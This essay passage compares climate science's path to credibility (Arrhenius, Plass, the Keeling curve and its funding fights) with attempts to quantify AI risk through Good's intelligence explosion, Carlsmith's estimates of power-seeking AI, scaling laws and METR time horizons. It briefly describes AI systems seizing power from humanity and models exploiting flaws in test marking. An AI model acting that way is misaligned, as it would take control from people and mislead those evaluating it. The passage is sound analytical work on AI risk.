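Arrhenius made several of these points in a long reply in 1901. Other scientists seem not to have noticed or understood it, and the objections became widely accepted. In 1931 the American physicist E. O. Hulburt calculated that doubling carbon dioxide would cause about 4°C of warming, but he published in a journal that few meteorologists read. An official US Weather Bureau publication called the overlap with water vapour a "fatal blow" to the theory. As late as 1951 the American Meteorological Society's main reference work stated that scientists had abandoned the theory because of this overlap.

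The objection failed once better instruments became available. Measurements in the 1940s showed that what had looked like broad absorption bands were clusters of narrow lines, with gaps through which radiation could pass. The lines of carbon dioxide did not exactly coincide with those of water vapour. In 1952 the physicist Lewis Kaplan used a computer to show that more carbon dioxide in the upper air must change the balance of radiation. Plass then answered the critics for general readers in *Carbon Dioxide and the Climate* (American Scientist, 1956). He conceded that the air was already opaque within about one micron of the centre of the main carbon dioxide band, but explained that the effect came from hundreds of weaker lines further out. Water vapour would reduce his calculated warming by at most 20%, and he thought that lines he had left out would restore much of that.

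This story gives some support to the view that the climate warnings succeeded because their mechanism could be calculated. The critics had to say which step they thought was wrong, and their claims were definite enough for later scientists to test. After Kaplan and Plass tested them, nobody could dismiss greenhouse warming with the old argument about absorption, although Weart judges Plass's own figures too crude to have convinced his colleagues.

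One difficulty with this reply is that a mechanism people can check is of little use until somebody funds the work, and here that took decades. The faults in Ångström's argument could have been corrected from the start, but they stood for half a century because hardly anyone thought the question worth pursuing. The measurements that exposed them came from military research, whose sponsors wanted to know how infrared travels through the air and had little interest in future climates.

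The other difficulty is that the men who made the calculations were mostly unworried by them. Arrhenius expected a doubling of carbon dioxide to take thousands of years at the rate people then burned coal, and he did not think a warmer Sweden would be bad. Callendar thought a little warming would do no harm. Plass did write of "a serious problem to future generations", but he placed it several centuries ahead and cared more about the ice ages. To judge whether to be afraid, people needed to know not only how much warming to expect but also how fast the gas was accumulating, which they could not learn from any of the four calculations.

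### Good's argument as a chain

Good's intelligence explosion resembles the water vapour feedback in Arrhenius's calculation, in which warming adds water vapour to the air and the vapour causes more warming. According to Archer and Pierrehumbert, this feedback roughly doubles the original warming. In simplified form, each degree of direct warming brings another half a degree, which brings a quarter, then an eighth, and the total approaches two degrees. The total is limited because each round is half the size of the last. If each round were as large as the one before, the warming would have no limit.

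Good claimed that machine design would behave in this unlimited way. People must first be able to build an ultraintelligent machine, which could by definition design a better one. His argument then needs at least three more premises, not all of which he wrote down:

1. Each improvement in the machine helps with the next one at least as much as the last improvement did.
2. Nothing outside the machine's intellect, such as a shortage of parts or the time it takes to run an experiment, slows the process down.
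3. People may be unable to control the result.

Good had no law or measurement to support the first two. Arrhenius could estimate his feedback because physicists had measured how much water vapour air holds at each temperature. Nobody in 1965 had measured how much a better machine designer improves the next design, because no machine had yet designed a better machine.

Later writers have put the argument into equations, which makes the gap easier to see. A simple version, which Good did not use in his 1965 paper, is

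dI/dt = c · Iᵏ

where I is the machine's ability as a designer, dI/dt is the rate at which that ability grows, c sets the overall pace and k is the strength of the feedback. If k is below 1, growth continues, but in proportion to the machine's ability it keeps slowing down. If k is exactly 1, ability grows exponentially, like money at compound interest. If k is above 1, growth speeds up so much that the equation gives an infinite ability at a finite date. No real machine could be infinitely able, so in practice some physical limit would take over first, but a great deal might happen before then.

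The table starts from an ability of 1 and takes c as 0.1 per year. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

| Years | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 15 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 19 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |

The explosion comes in year 20 if k is 1.5 and never comes if k is 0.5. Yet after five years the three cases are almost the same, so even a close observer of the early rounds might not know which one he was in. The pace matters as much to policymakers. If c were 0.01 instead of 0.1, the explosion in the last column would come after 200 years.

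In 1965 no observation could determine c or k, and there was no agreed unit for I. Carbon dioxide is measured in parts per million and warming in degrees, but a scientist who wanted to test Good's argument would first have had to decide what to measure. When Ångström challenged Arrhenius with an experiment, others could show that Ångström was wrong. But no measurement could have settled the matter for a sceptic who doubted that k was above 1, just as none could settle the dispute between Samuel and Wiener.

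### Later attempts to supply numbers

Researchers have only recently begun to estimate how strong the feedback is, as Cunningham and colleagues did in September 2026. Such an estimate needs evidence of how much AI systems speed up the work of building their successors, and researchers could not collect that evidence until such systems existed.

Another approach leaves the equation aside and puts a probability on each premise. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2022) did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which asks whether AI systems that plan and act strategically will take power from humanity by 2070. He gave each of six premises a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

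- It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems: 65%.
- People have strong incentives to build and use them: 80%.
- Systems that do not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to use: 40%.
- Some of the systems in use seek power in ways that do enormous damage: 65%.
- This grows until humanity as a whole has permanently lost power: 40%.
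- That outcome is an existential catastrophe: 95%.

Multiplied together, these come to about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Like Plass's instruction to rescale his temperatures, the format lets a reader who disagrees with one number replace it and see how the result changes. The result is very sensitive to such changes. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five figures gives 12%, and subtracting ten from each gives less than 2%. Plass could also expect that someone would eventually measure the quantity he had guessed. Carlsmith's 40% for the third premise is a considered judgement, and a reader who prefers 20% has no experiment to appeal to. Breaking an argument into steps makes it clearer where people disagree, but the mechanism becomes calculable only if somebody can test the steps.

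The lack of a past catastrophe does not fully explain why the risk from advanced AI is hard to calculate. Severe reactor accidents were also too rare for useful statistics, yet nuclear engineers found a way to estimate their probability. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published its Reactor Safety Study, which broke a catastrophic failure down into smaller ones, gave each a probability and combined them through a logical diagram. Engineers could do this because they knew the parts of a reactor and could list most of the ways they fail. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) considers whether the method would carry over to advanced AI and finds that it fits poorly. General-purpose systems work in open-ended settings, so nobody can list their failures in advance, and they can fail in ways that hide the error.

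The paper draws on a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. Jackson and colleagues conclude that there is no consensus on which current methods are best, although the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act tells developers to use "state of the art" ones. Most work on catastrophic risk from AI is still qualitative, with few ways to attach probabilities to scenarios or compare them. Jackson and colleagues compare two proposals for doing better, one based on detailed scenarios and the other on networks of conditional probabilities, but do not offer a finished model of any risk. They concentrate on criminals or states misusing AI for cyberattacks and weapons, and cover only part of the problem of losing control of AI. Methods for assessing the danger that Turing, Wiener and Good described are therefore even less developed than those for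 assessing misuse.

These dates also count against calculability as a full explanation. Governments began to found AI safety institutes in 2023, three years before this paper reported that experts had no agreed way to calculate the risk, so officials did not need a calculable mechanism before they would act. For climate, governments had Arrhenius's calculation for 92 years, and Plass's for 32, before they founded the IPCC. The physics may have helped scientists take the subject seriously once they looked at it, but something else had to draw their attention to it.

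## The Keeling curve and the persuasive force of a measured trend

When Revelle spoke to Congress in 1956, nobody had shown that carbon dioxide was building up in the air. Callendar had claimed in 1938 that the level had risen by about 10% since the 1890s, but he relied on old measurements that most meteorologists thought far too unreliable, according to Weart's *The Discovery of the Risk of Global Warming*. Within a few years, Charles David Keeling showed that the gas was building up. His record from Mauna Loa, known as the Keeling curve, is the best evidence for the idea that a warning needs a measured trend behind it before governments will act.

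### A steady number

Carbon dioxide readings from before the late 1950s ranged from under 200 ppm near the North Pole to over 350 ppm near the equator, as Keeling recalled in *The Influence of Mauna Loa Observatory on the Development of Atmospheric CO2 Research*. In 1954 a conference in Stockholm called for regular measurements, and Scandinavian institutions set up 15 stations, where staff absorbed the gas in a chemical solution. Their results varied widely from place to place and day to day. A factory, a forest or a flock of sheep could change the level, according to Weart's *Money for Keeling* (AIP, 2024). Carl-Gustaf Rossby, who directed the meteorological institute in Stockholm, thought it "almost hopeless" to follow slow changes in the atmosphere this way.

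Keeling, then a young researcher at the California Institute of Technology, used a slower, more exact method that took him over an hour per sample. He collected air in glass flasks and chilled it with liquid nitrogen, which froze the carbon dioxide and let the nitrogen and oxygen pass. He then warmed the carbon dioxide back into a gas and measured its pressure with a manometer, a column of mercury that moves as the gas pushes on it. At a fixed volume and temperature, the pressure of a gas is proportional to the number of molecules in it, so he could calculate what share of the air was carbon dioxide. He adapted the manometer from a design in a 1916 paper.

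In 1955 Keeling began sampling among dense vegetation, where he expected local disturbances to be worst. But on sunny days the air a few tens of metres from the plants nearly always contained close to 315 ppm of carbon dioxide. He found about the same value on ocean beaches, at sea near the equator and high in the mountains of California, where it hardly changed over five days. He concluded that the air had a background level, which the scatter in earlier measurements had hidden. He later judged that his predecessors had overrated their technique and so blamed the atmosphere for scatter that came from their methods. The steady background made a trend worth looking for, since a rise of 1 ppm a year would take decades to stand out among readings that differed by 50 ppm or more.

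### The first readings from Mauna Loa

The manometer was too slow for a worldwide programme, so Keeling proposed an infrared gas analyser, which shines infrared light through air and records how much the carbon dioxide absorbs. This absorption is also what makes carbon dioxide a greenhouse gas. The analyser works continuously but has to be checked against gases of known composition, which Keeling could prepare with his manometer. The manufacturer had designed it for factories and did not claim it was accurate enough for his purpose.

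Early in 1956 Keeling had a 15-minute interview with Harry Wexler, the research director of the US Weather Bureau, who decided to back continuous measurements on Mauna Loa. Wexler hoped to pay for them out of the International Geophysical Year. Most of the planners thought the equipment needlessly expensive, because the Scandinavian readings varied so much that cheap chemical methods seemed good enough. Revelle, who hired Keeling at Scripps that summer, preferred to survey the air and oceans from ships and aircraft and repeat the surveys in 10 or 20 years. He put the surveys first and would not sign Keeling's travel orders for Hawaii. In March 1958 Ben Harlin and Jack Pales installed the analyser without Keeling.

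The average for that first month was 313.4 ppm. The level rose by more than 1 ppm in April and was higher still in May. Then the power failed for several weeks, and when measurements resumed in July the level had dropped below its March value. Keeling began to fear that the level would be "hopelessly erratic". But from November it climbed month by month, and in 1959 the first year's pattern repeated almost exactly. The level peaked in May, just before northern plants put out new leaves, fell while they grew, and rose again as plant matter decayed.

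Keeling published these results in a four-page paper, *The Concentration and Isotopic Abundances of Carbon Dioxide in the Atmosphere* (1960). To explain the seasonal cycle, he used carbon-13, a slightly heavier form of carbon that plants take up less readily than ordinary carbon. The carbon dioxide that came and went with the seasons had about the same share of carbon-13 as land plants. The southern hemisphere, which has less vegetation at the relevant latitudes, showed no seasonal cycle.

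Keeling also reported that wherever he had more than a year of data, carbon dioxide levels were higher in the second year than in the first. At the South Pole, which had the longest record, the level was rising by about 1.3 ppm a year. Burning fossil fuel would have added about 1.4 ppm a year if all the gas had stayed in the air. Keeling advised against concluding from this that the oceans absorbed almost none of it. The seasonal swing in the north was several times larger than the annual rise, so a small change in whatever caused the swing could have masked what the oceans took up. Two years of readings were enough to detect a rise but too few to measure it well, and by early 1962 the longer record indicated that only about half of the gas was staying in the air.

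The rise has continued since. In May 2026 the monthly average at Mauna Loa reached a new peak of 432.00 ppm, 1.8 ppm above the previous May, according to UC San Diego's *Annual Carbon Dioxide Peak Reaches 432 Parts per Million* (2026). By June the usual summer decline had begun, and the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) reported 431.44 ppm in *Trends in CO2, CH4, N2O, SF6* (2026).

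### Why people believed it

Keeling tracked one physical quantity, so he had no weighting of indicators for critics to dispute. A part per million of dry air also means the same thing in Hawaii as in Antarctica, and the same in 1958 as today, provided that the instruments do not drift. Most of the work went into keeping the measurements comparable. At the South Pole, whoever filled the flasks first had to hold his breath and walk ten steps into the wind. *The Mauna Loa Carbon Dioxide Record* (Sundquist and Keeling, 2009; the second author is Keeling's son Ralph) describes a chain of reference gases in which staff checked each cylinder against a more carefully kept one, and finally against the manometer. Between 1959 and 1974 the main reference gases drifted by 0.06 ppm, while the carbon dioxide in the air rose by more than 10 ppm.

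These precautions did not prevent every error. Keeling had mixed his reference gases with pure nitrogen, and in the early 1970s his group discovered that the analysers responded differently when oxygen was present. Because the readings used a fixed unit, the group could correct the error by raising them all by 2.5 to 4 ppm, which moved the first monthly average to about 316 ppm. The correction was larger than the rise over the first two years, but it did little harm because most conclusions depended on differences between readings.

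The record was also continuous. Revelle had planned to measure once and return a decade or two later. That would have produced only two points, and a sceptic could have questioned whether the surveys were comparable or whether the level simply fluctuated. Scripps CO2 Program's *Keeling Curve Lessons* makes this argument by imagining the record with readings only every decade or two. Ralph Keeling, quoted in Mongabay's *Scientists mark 50th Anniversary of the Keeling Curve* (2008), compared the record with occasional surveys of the Atlantic's circulation and said that at that pace convincing evidence would have taken decades. Continuous readings also showed changes in the rate of increase. The annual average rose by 3.4% between 1959 and 1971, but Keeling and colleagues (1976) found that the rise had slowed in the mid-1960s and then accelerated, and that the South Pole had followed the same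 pattern.

Mauna Loa is an active volcano, so agreement between distant stations mattered all the more. Gas from its vents, along with fires, traffic and vegetation on the island, disturbed about half of the early records. Keeling therefore used only hours when the level held steady and the wind blew down the slope or strongly from the side. The level also rose at the South Pole, where neither a volcano nor traffic could explain it, so a critic could not easily attribute the rise to his choice of data. Walter Bischof, who took over the Swedish measurements in 1959, also adopted an infrared analyser, and the improbably low Scandinavian values disappeared.

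NOAA has run its own measurements on Mauna Loa alongside those of Scripps since May 1974. *Annual Carbon Dioxide Peak Passes Another Milestone* (Scripps Institution of Oceanography, 2025) reports that for May 2025 Scripps calculated 430.2 ppm and NOAA 430.5 ppm. A year later they again differed by only 0.3 ppm. Spain's weather service announced a record high from its own mountain station in *Record atmospheric CO₂ concentration at the Izaña Observatory in 2026* (AEMET, 2026). The early checks were less independent than the number of stations suggests, because Keeling's laboratory set the standards for samples from around the world. An error in those standards could have affected many stations at once, as the nitrogen problem affected the whole Scripps record. But it could hardly have produced a steady rise lasting decades, especially once other laboratories ran their own programmes.

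Scientists needed more than the rising level of carbon dioxide to identify its source. Suess's work on carbon-14 had already shown that some of the carbon in the air came from fossil fuel. Carbon-13 provided another check, because coal and oil come from ancient organisms and contain relatively little of it, so burning them should lower its share in the air. Keeling's group compared air from 1955 and 1956 with air from 1977 and 1978, and the isotopes supported their account of where the carbon came from and where it went. Burning forests would also lower the share of carbon-13, so scientists also needed carbon-14, which living trees contain and fossil fuels do not, to tell the two sources apart.

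Burning also uses up oxygen, whereas a volcano or a warming sea can release carbon dioxide without doing so. In the late 1980s Ralph Keeling developed a way to measure oxygen precisely enough to detect a fall of a few molecules per million each year. His results confirmed that combustion was the main cause, but he published them in the 1990s, too late to help persuade governments to found the IPCC. Before then the case rested on the isotopes and on fuel statistics. According to the Scripps CO2 Program, the curve closely matches the rise expected if 57% of fossil-fuel emissions stayed in the air. Scientists chose that figure to fit the two ends of the record, so the match at those points is not evidence of the cause. The same figure also reproduces how the rise steepens between them as people burn more fuel, which is better evidence.

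### What the curve cannot show

The Keeling curve records the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air, not temperature or harm. In his 1978 account, Keeling called the rise in carbon dioxide "unquestionable" but described the danger of higher temperatures as something "many scientists now claim". Someone who accepted every reading could still believe that clouds would cancel the warming, or that a warmer world would be pleasant. Scientists did not settle on warming as the main risk until the curve had been rising for nearly twenty years.

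The Mauna Loa readings are alarming only when combined with the physics in the previous section. They show carbon dioxide rising from about 316 ppm in March 1958 to 432 ppm in May 2026, which leads to about 1.3°C of eventual warming according to the formula in that section. If Ångström had been right that a trace of carbon dioxide already blocked all the heat it could, the same curve would have interested botanists and ocean chemists without causing alarm.

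No one could simply extend the line into the future either, because the level in 2050 depends on how much fuel people burn and how much of the gas the oceans and plants absorb. Keeling wrote in 1978 that nobody knew enough to predict how much they would absorb over the coming centuries. He wanted the measurements to continue partly so that scientists could use them to test their models of this process.

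### Paying for the measurements

Keeling spent most of his career looking for money to pay for his measurements, which suggests that governments found the trend less compelling than later writers do. The Southern California Air Pollution Foundation, which car and oil companies had created to study smog, sponsored his first survey of California. His supervisor's application mentioned that carbon dioxide might affect the climate, but AIP doubts that this influenced the decision.

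The first funding crisis came in November 1958, eight months after the readings on Mauna Loa began, when the money from the International Geophysical Year was running out. Suess asked Revelle to give Keeling about $10,000 meant for Suess's own carbon-14 research, then turned to the Atomic Energy Commission to support his laboratory. The National Science Foundation, the main US agency for basic research, later gave Keeling grants to carry on.

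Congress cut the science agencies' budgets just as the data were beginning to look reliable. Keeling had to shut down the continuous analyser at the South Pole at the end of 1963, and staff on Mauna Loa heard that their station would probably close too. The Mauna Loa programme needed about $100,000 a year. Its analyser broke down in the spring of 1964, leaving a gap that is still visible in the curve. Keeling used the breakdown to argue for a full-time technician, and he and his allies found just enough money to continue.

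In 1965 a presidential panel recommended that the measurements continue for several decades, but this brought in only minimal funding. Sundquist and Keeling found in the correspondence that, within weeks of the recommendation, a Weather Bureau manager invited a Swedish expert to help start a rival government programme that would relieve Keeling of the work. Officials at the National Science Foundation, which existed to support new discoveries, warned Keeling that they would not pay for "routine monitoring" indefinitely. The measurements were most useful if they continued without interruption, but years of similar readings looked dull to the people who approved grants.

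Severe cuts threatened the programme again in 1970, but this time the environmental movement helped it. Officials created a budget category for monitoring climatic change, and its funding quadrupled between 1971 and 1975. A unit of NOAA took over running the observatory in 1973. It paid for the work from a budget for "inadvertent climate modification", under an administrative structure that dated back to the tracking of nuclear test fallout.

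By early 1981 the National Science Foundation had decided to stop paying for the routine measurements. The Department of Energy agreed to step in, but the new Reagan administration then announced that it would end the department's spending on them. Representative Al Gore held a hearing in March at which Revelle testified. The publicity embarrassed the administration, and the measurements survived. The department attached peculiar conditions to its support, at one point demanding two new discoveries a year.

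Even after the record became famous, its funding remained insecure. Keeling died in 2005, and in 2013 budget cuts nearly ended the Scripps programme, which his son was then running. His son appealed for donations on Twitter and raised enough to pay salaries until other money arrived. These disputes were over barely $200,000 a year, according to AIP.

The latest threat to the observatory and the wider network came in 2025, when the Trump administration proposed a budget for the following year that would have closed the Mauna Loa laboratory, as Freedman reported in *Trump admin tries to kill the most indisputable evidence of human-caused climate change*. The proposal contained the line "Total, Climate Research: $0", according to Eos, a news magazine for earth scientists. Mongabay's *Trump's budget would end 7 decades of climate data collection* (2025) quotes Ralph Keeling calling NOAA's work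 "the backbone" of the global effort to track greenhouse gases. Congress preserved most of NOAA's budget, but Eco-Business' *Fisheries and climate research face deep cuts under Trump budget plan* reports complaints that the White House then withheld some of the money.

The administration's proposal for 2027 would again remove the funding for Mauna Loa. In April 2026, a separate pause in federal grants forced staff at NOAA's Global Monitoring Laboratory to stop work until the money arrived on the 16th, according to Inside Climate News' *NOAA Defends Cuts to Research and Climate Monitoring at Budget Hearing*. The observatory has had limited facilities since a volcanic eruption in November 2022 buried more than a mile of its access road. For a time, scientists measured carbon dioxide on the neighbouring mountain of Maunakea instead. NOAA staff restarted the Mauna Loa measurements in 2023 with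 solar panels and batteries brought in by helicopter. The road has reopened, but the observatory is limited to essential work until renovations are complete.

### Twenty-eight years without an IPCC

Keeling published the rise in atmospheric carbon dioxide in 1960, and governments founded the IPCC in 1988. If a measured trend were enough to produce an institution, the delay should have been much shorter. In those 28 years the US government did not settle which agency should pay for the readings. The curve was climbing both in 1970, when the programme nearly lost its funding, and a few years later, when funds were plentiful. Public interest in the environment had changed in between, which suggests that the measurements depended on public concern more than they created it.

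The trend arguably mattered most once years of readings had accumulated. The 1965 panel projected future levels using Keeling's finding that about half of emitted carbon dioxide stayed in the air. By the early 1970s the record was helping to launch international research on the gas's effects. When governments asked for an assessment in 1988, thirty years of readings had already shown that the gas was increasing, so experts could concentrate on how much the Earth would warm. A programme begun that year could not have recovered the earlier readings. Bert Bolin, the IPCC's first chairman, knew the data well because Keeling had spent a year in Sweden analysing them with him.

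This is a good argument for long measurements, but it implies that they mattered less to the history than the curve's fame suggests. Keeling himself thought that the Scandinavian programme, under Bischof, would have produced much more accurate data within a year or two. But he doubted that anyone would soon have established a station as good as Mauna Loa, because the Scandinavians lacked the money. By the mid-1980s scientists could also measure past levels of carbon dioxide in air trapped in polar ice. Without Keeling, governments in 1988 would probably still have known that the gas was rising, though from a shorter and rougher record that left more room for dispute.

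## Compute, scaling laws and task horizons as AI's late measured trends

When Keeling began his measurements in 1958, he knew to track carbon dioxide in the air. A scientist who shared Wiener's worry in 1960 could have measured several things about computers, but none of them would have shown how close a machine was to outthinking people.

Chess had the best scale for measuring machine progress. In 1960 the US Chess Federation adopted Arpad Elo's rating system, which calculates a player's rating from wins and losses, and in 1967 Mac Hack, a program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, played in human tournaments and earned a rating. A graph of the best programs' ratings would have climbed for thirty years, until IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997. But Deep Blue could only play chess, so anyone who had treated the graph as a warning would have prepared for a danger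 that did not arrive.

The most famous curve of the period came from Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of the chip maker Intel. In 1965, the year of Good's paper, he noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling about every year and expected this to continue for at least ten years. In 1975 he revised his estimate of the doubling time to two years. The trend, known as Moore's law, held for more than 50 years, according to *How do you measure an AI boom?*, a 2026 New York Times article reprinted in The Star.

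The roboticist Hans Moravec turned Moore's trend in component counts into a forecast about minds. In *Mind Children* (1988), he estimated how much arithmetic a computer would need to do the work of the human retina, then scaled the figure up to the whole brain. He arrived at about 10 trillion operations per second and expected a supercomputer to reach that speed by 2010. Japan's Earth Simulator passed it in 2002, but it ran climate models, and nobody thought it was as intelligent as a person. Moravec had by then raised his estimate tenfold, and supercomputers soon passed the new figure too. His curve was a sound forecast of hardware, but it provided no evidence that a machine that could do more arithmetic would be more intelligent.

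### More arithmetic, smaller errors

That evidence came only after 2010, when researchers began to train very large neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting millions or billions of internal numbers. A network's training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. In *AI and Compute* (2018), Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI estimated that the training compute of the largest systems they knew of had grown 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months.

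Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, has since built a longer series that includes systems from as early as the 1950s. In its 2022 analysis, training compute doubled about every 20 months until around 2010, roughly in line with Moore's law, and about every six months after that. Somebody could have started this record in Wiener's time, but nobody then had reason to think it would indicate danger. Arrhenius, by contrast, had worked out why carbon dioxide mattered sixty years before Keeling measured it. OpenAI's doubling time implies that compute grew more than elevenfold a year, while Epoch's later estimate is four- to fivefold. OpenAI's figure was higher because it relied on a few record-breaking systems from a period of unusually fast growth.

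A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's prediction error to its compute, size or data. Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, made such formulas famous in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). A language model learns by predicting the next fragment of text, and its average error is called the loss. Kaplan's team found that the loss fell smoothly as models grew, and that ten times the compute reduced it by about 11%. Some of the trends held over more than a ten-million-fold range.

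Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind improved on this in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). Their formula for the loss L is

L = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

Here N is the number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and D is the number of text fragments in the training data. Even a perfect model would have an error of 1.69, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. The second term is the error added by the model's limited size, and the third is the error added by limited data.

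DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion fragments, so the formula gives it a loss of 1.69 + 0.05 + 0.25, or 1.99. Chinchilla, which Hoffmann's team built to test the formula, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion fragments. Its loss comes to 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94, for roughly the same compute. Chinchilla did beat Gopher on most tests. Researchers at Epoch later recovered data from one of the paper's graphs and found that the formula's constants fitted the data poorly, but the general form of the law still held.

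Scaling laws let developers calculate how far more compute would lower a model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, much as physics had let scientists calculate how far more carbon dioxide would warm the planet. But no formula converts a loss of 1.94 into a list of things the model can do, let alone into a degree of danger.

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family share the same training methods. With ten times the compute, a model could complete tasks nearly three times as long. The relationship held fairly well over a ten-thousand-fold range of compute, though it flattened at the top. They did not consider the evidence decisive because it came from only two families.

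### How METR builds a time horizon

The length of a task has become the best-known measure of what AI models can do. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed the 50% time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. Most of them worked at Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. METR describes its current method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*:

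1. Staff collect self-contained tasks that a computer can mark automatically, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The suite they introduced in January 2026 has 228.
2. They pay professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks, and take the geometric mean of the successful times. Where they have no reliable times, they use estimates.
3. The AI model attempts each task six times, with software that lets it use tools. Reviewers check for runs in which it exploited a flaw in the marking.
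4. Staff fit a curve to the results, which gives the model's chance of success at each task length.
5. They read off the length at which the chance is 50%.
6. They plot the horizons of the leading models against their release dates and calculate how long the horizon takes to double.

The curve in the fourth step has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon and b is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. Suppose that h is 60 minutes and b is 1, a value chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. The model then succeeds at 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

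The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time people need for a task, and AI models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. The human times are those of a newcomer, such as a freelance contractor, and someone who already knew the project would need less. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average across tasks, and results vary widely among tasks of similar length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

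The table shows some of the leading models. The first five estimates come from METR's January 2026 announcement of the new suite. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, by the journalist Timothy Lee (2026).

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
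| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

The doubling time depends on which years METR includes. It is 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a setting that limits how steep the fitted curve can be. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, so the January figures for those models are somewhat too high. The width of the intervals matters more. David Rein, a METR researcher, told Lee that the measurement for Opus 4.6 was extremely noisy.

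In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. According to The Decoder, Mythos was the first model in that range, and METR gives no precise estimates there. METR's task suite has too few tasks that such models fail. It contains 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five.

In November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update on what AI models can do and why it is getting harder to measure. METR's new test suite has much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but the models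 did worse when the work called for judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

Epoch AI deals with the ceiling differently, by combining many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. A statistical model jointly estimates each test's difficulty and each AI model's ability, so Epoch can add harder tests as old ones become too easy. Epoch fixed the scale arbitrarily by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, 166. Claude Fable 5.1 was two points behind it and GPT-5.6 Sol four, as Epoch's Jaeho Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led 167 to 164, so the models' order depends on which tests the index includes.

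### Forecasting a month of work

A working month is about 167 hours, so the horizon would have to double 3.8 times from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours to reach it. That would take 11 months at 89 days per doubling and about 25 months at 196 days. The first model with a one-month horizon would then appear between January 2027 and early 2028.

That range leaves out the uncertainty about the starting point. The table repeats the calculation from both ends of the interval for Opus 4.6.

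| Horizon in February 2026 | Doubling every 89 days | Every 131 days | Every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 15 months | 22 months | 33 months |
| 12 hours | 11 months | 16 months | 25 months |
| 66 hours | 4 months | 6 months | 9 months |

Even if the trend continues, the wait could be anything from four months to nearly three years, and the trend may not continue. Whitfill and colleagues argue that the horizon grows in proportion to the compute that companies use for research and training. Using OpenAI's projections, in which this compute grows more slowly after about 2028, they found that models would reach one-month tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. At an 80% success rate, the delay would be seven years.

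Their calculation assumes that AI does not by itself greatly speed up AI research. METR has since found signs that it may be doing so at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and attributed most of it to AI.

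Carbon dioxide is far easier to forecast than AI task horizons. The level at Mauna Loa reached 400 ppm in May 2013 and 432 ppm in May 2026, a rise of about 2.5 ppm a year. At that pace it will reach about 457 ppm in May 2036. At half that pace it would reach 444 ppm, and at a pace 50% faster, 469 ppm. An error of 50% in the pace changes the forecast by only about 3%, because nearly all the carbon dioxide that will be in the air in 2036 is already there. By contrast, if METR's two doubling times each held for ten years, the resulting horizons would differ by a factor of more than six million.

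Because the growth is exponential, even large errors in the measured horizons shift the forecast date of a milestone relatively little. If METR had overestimated every horizon tenfold, a given milestone would arrive only 3.3 doublings later, which is less than two years even at the slower rate. As long as the growth continues, an official can use the chart to estimate whether AI will be able to do month-long tasks this decade.

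### Four differences from the Keeling curve

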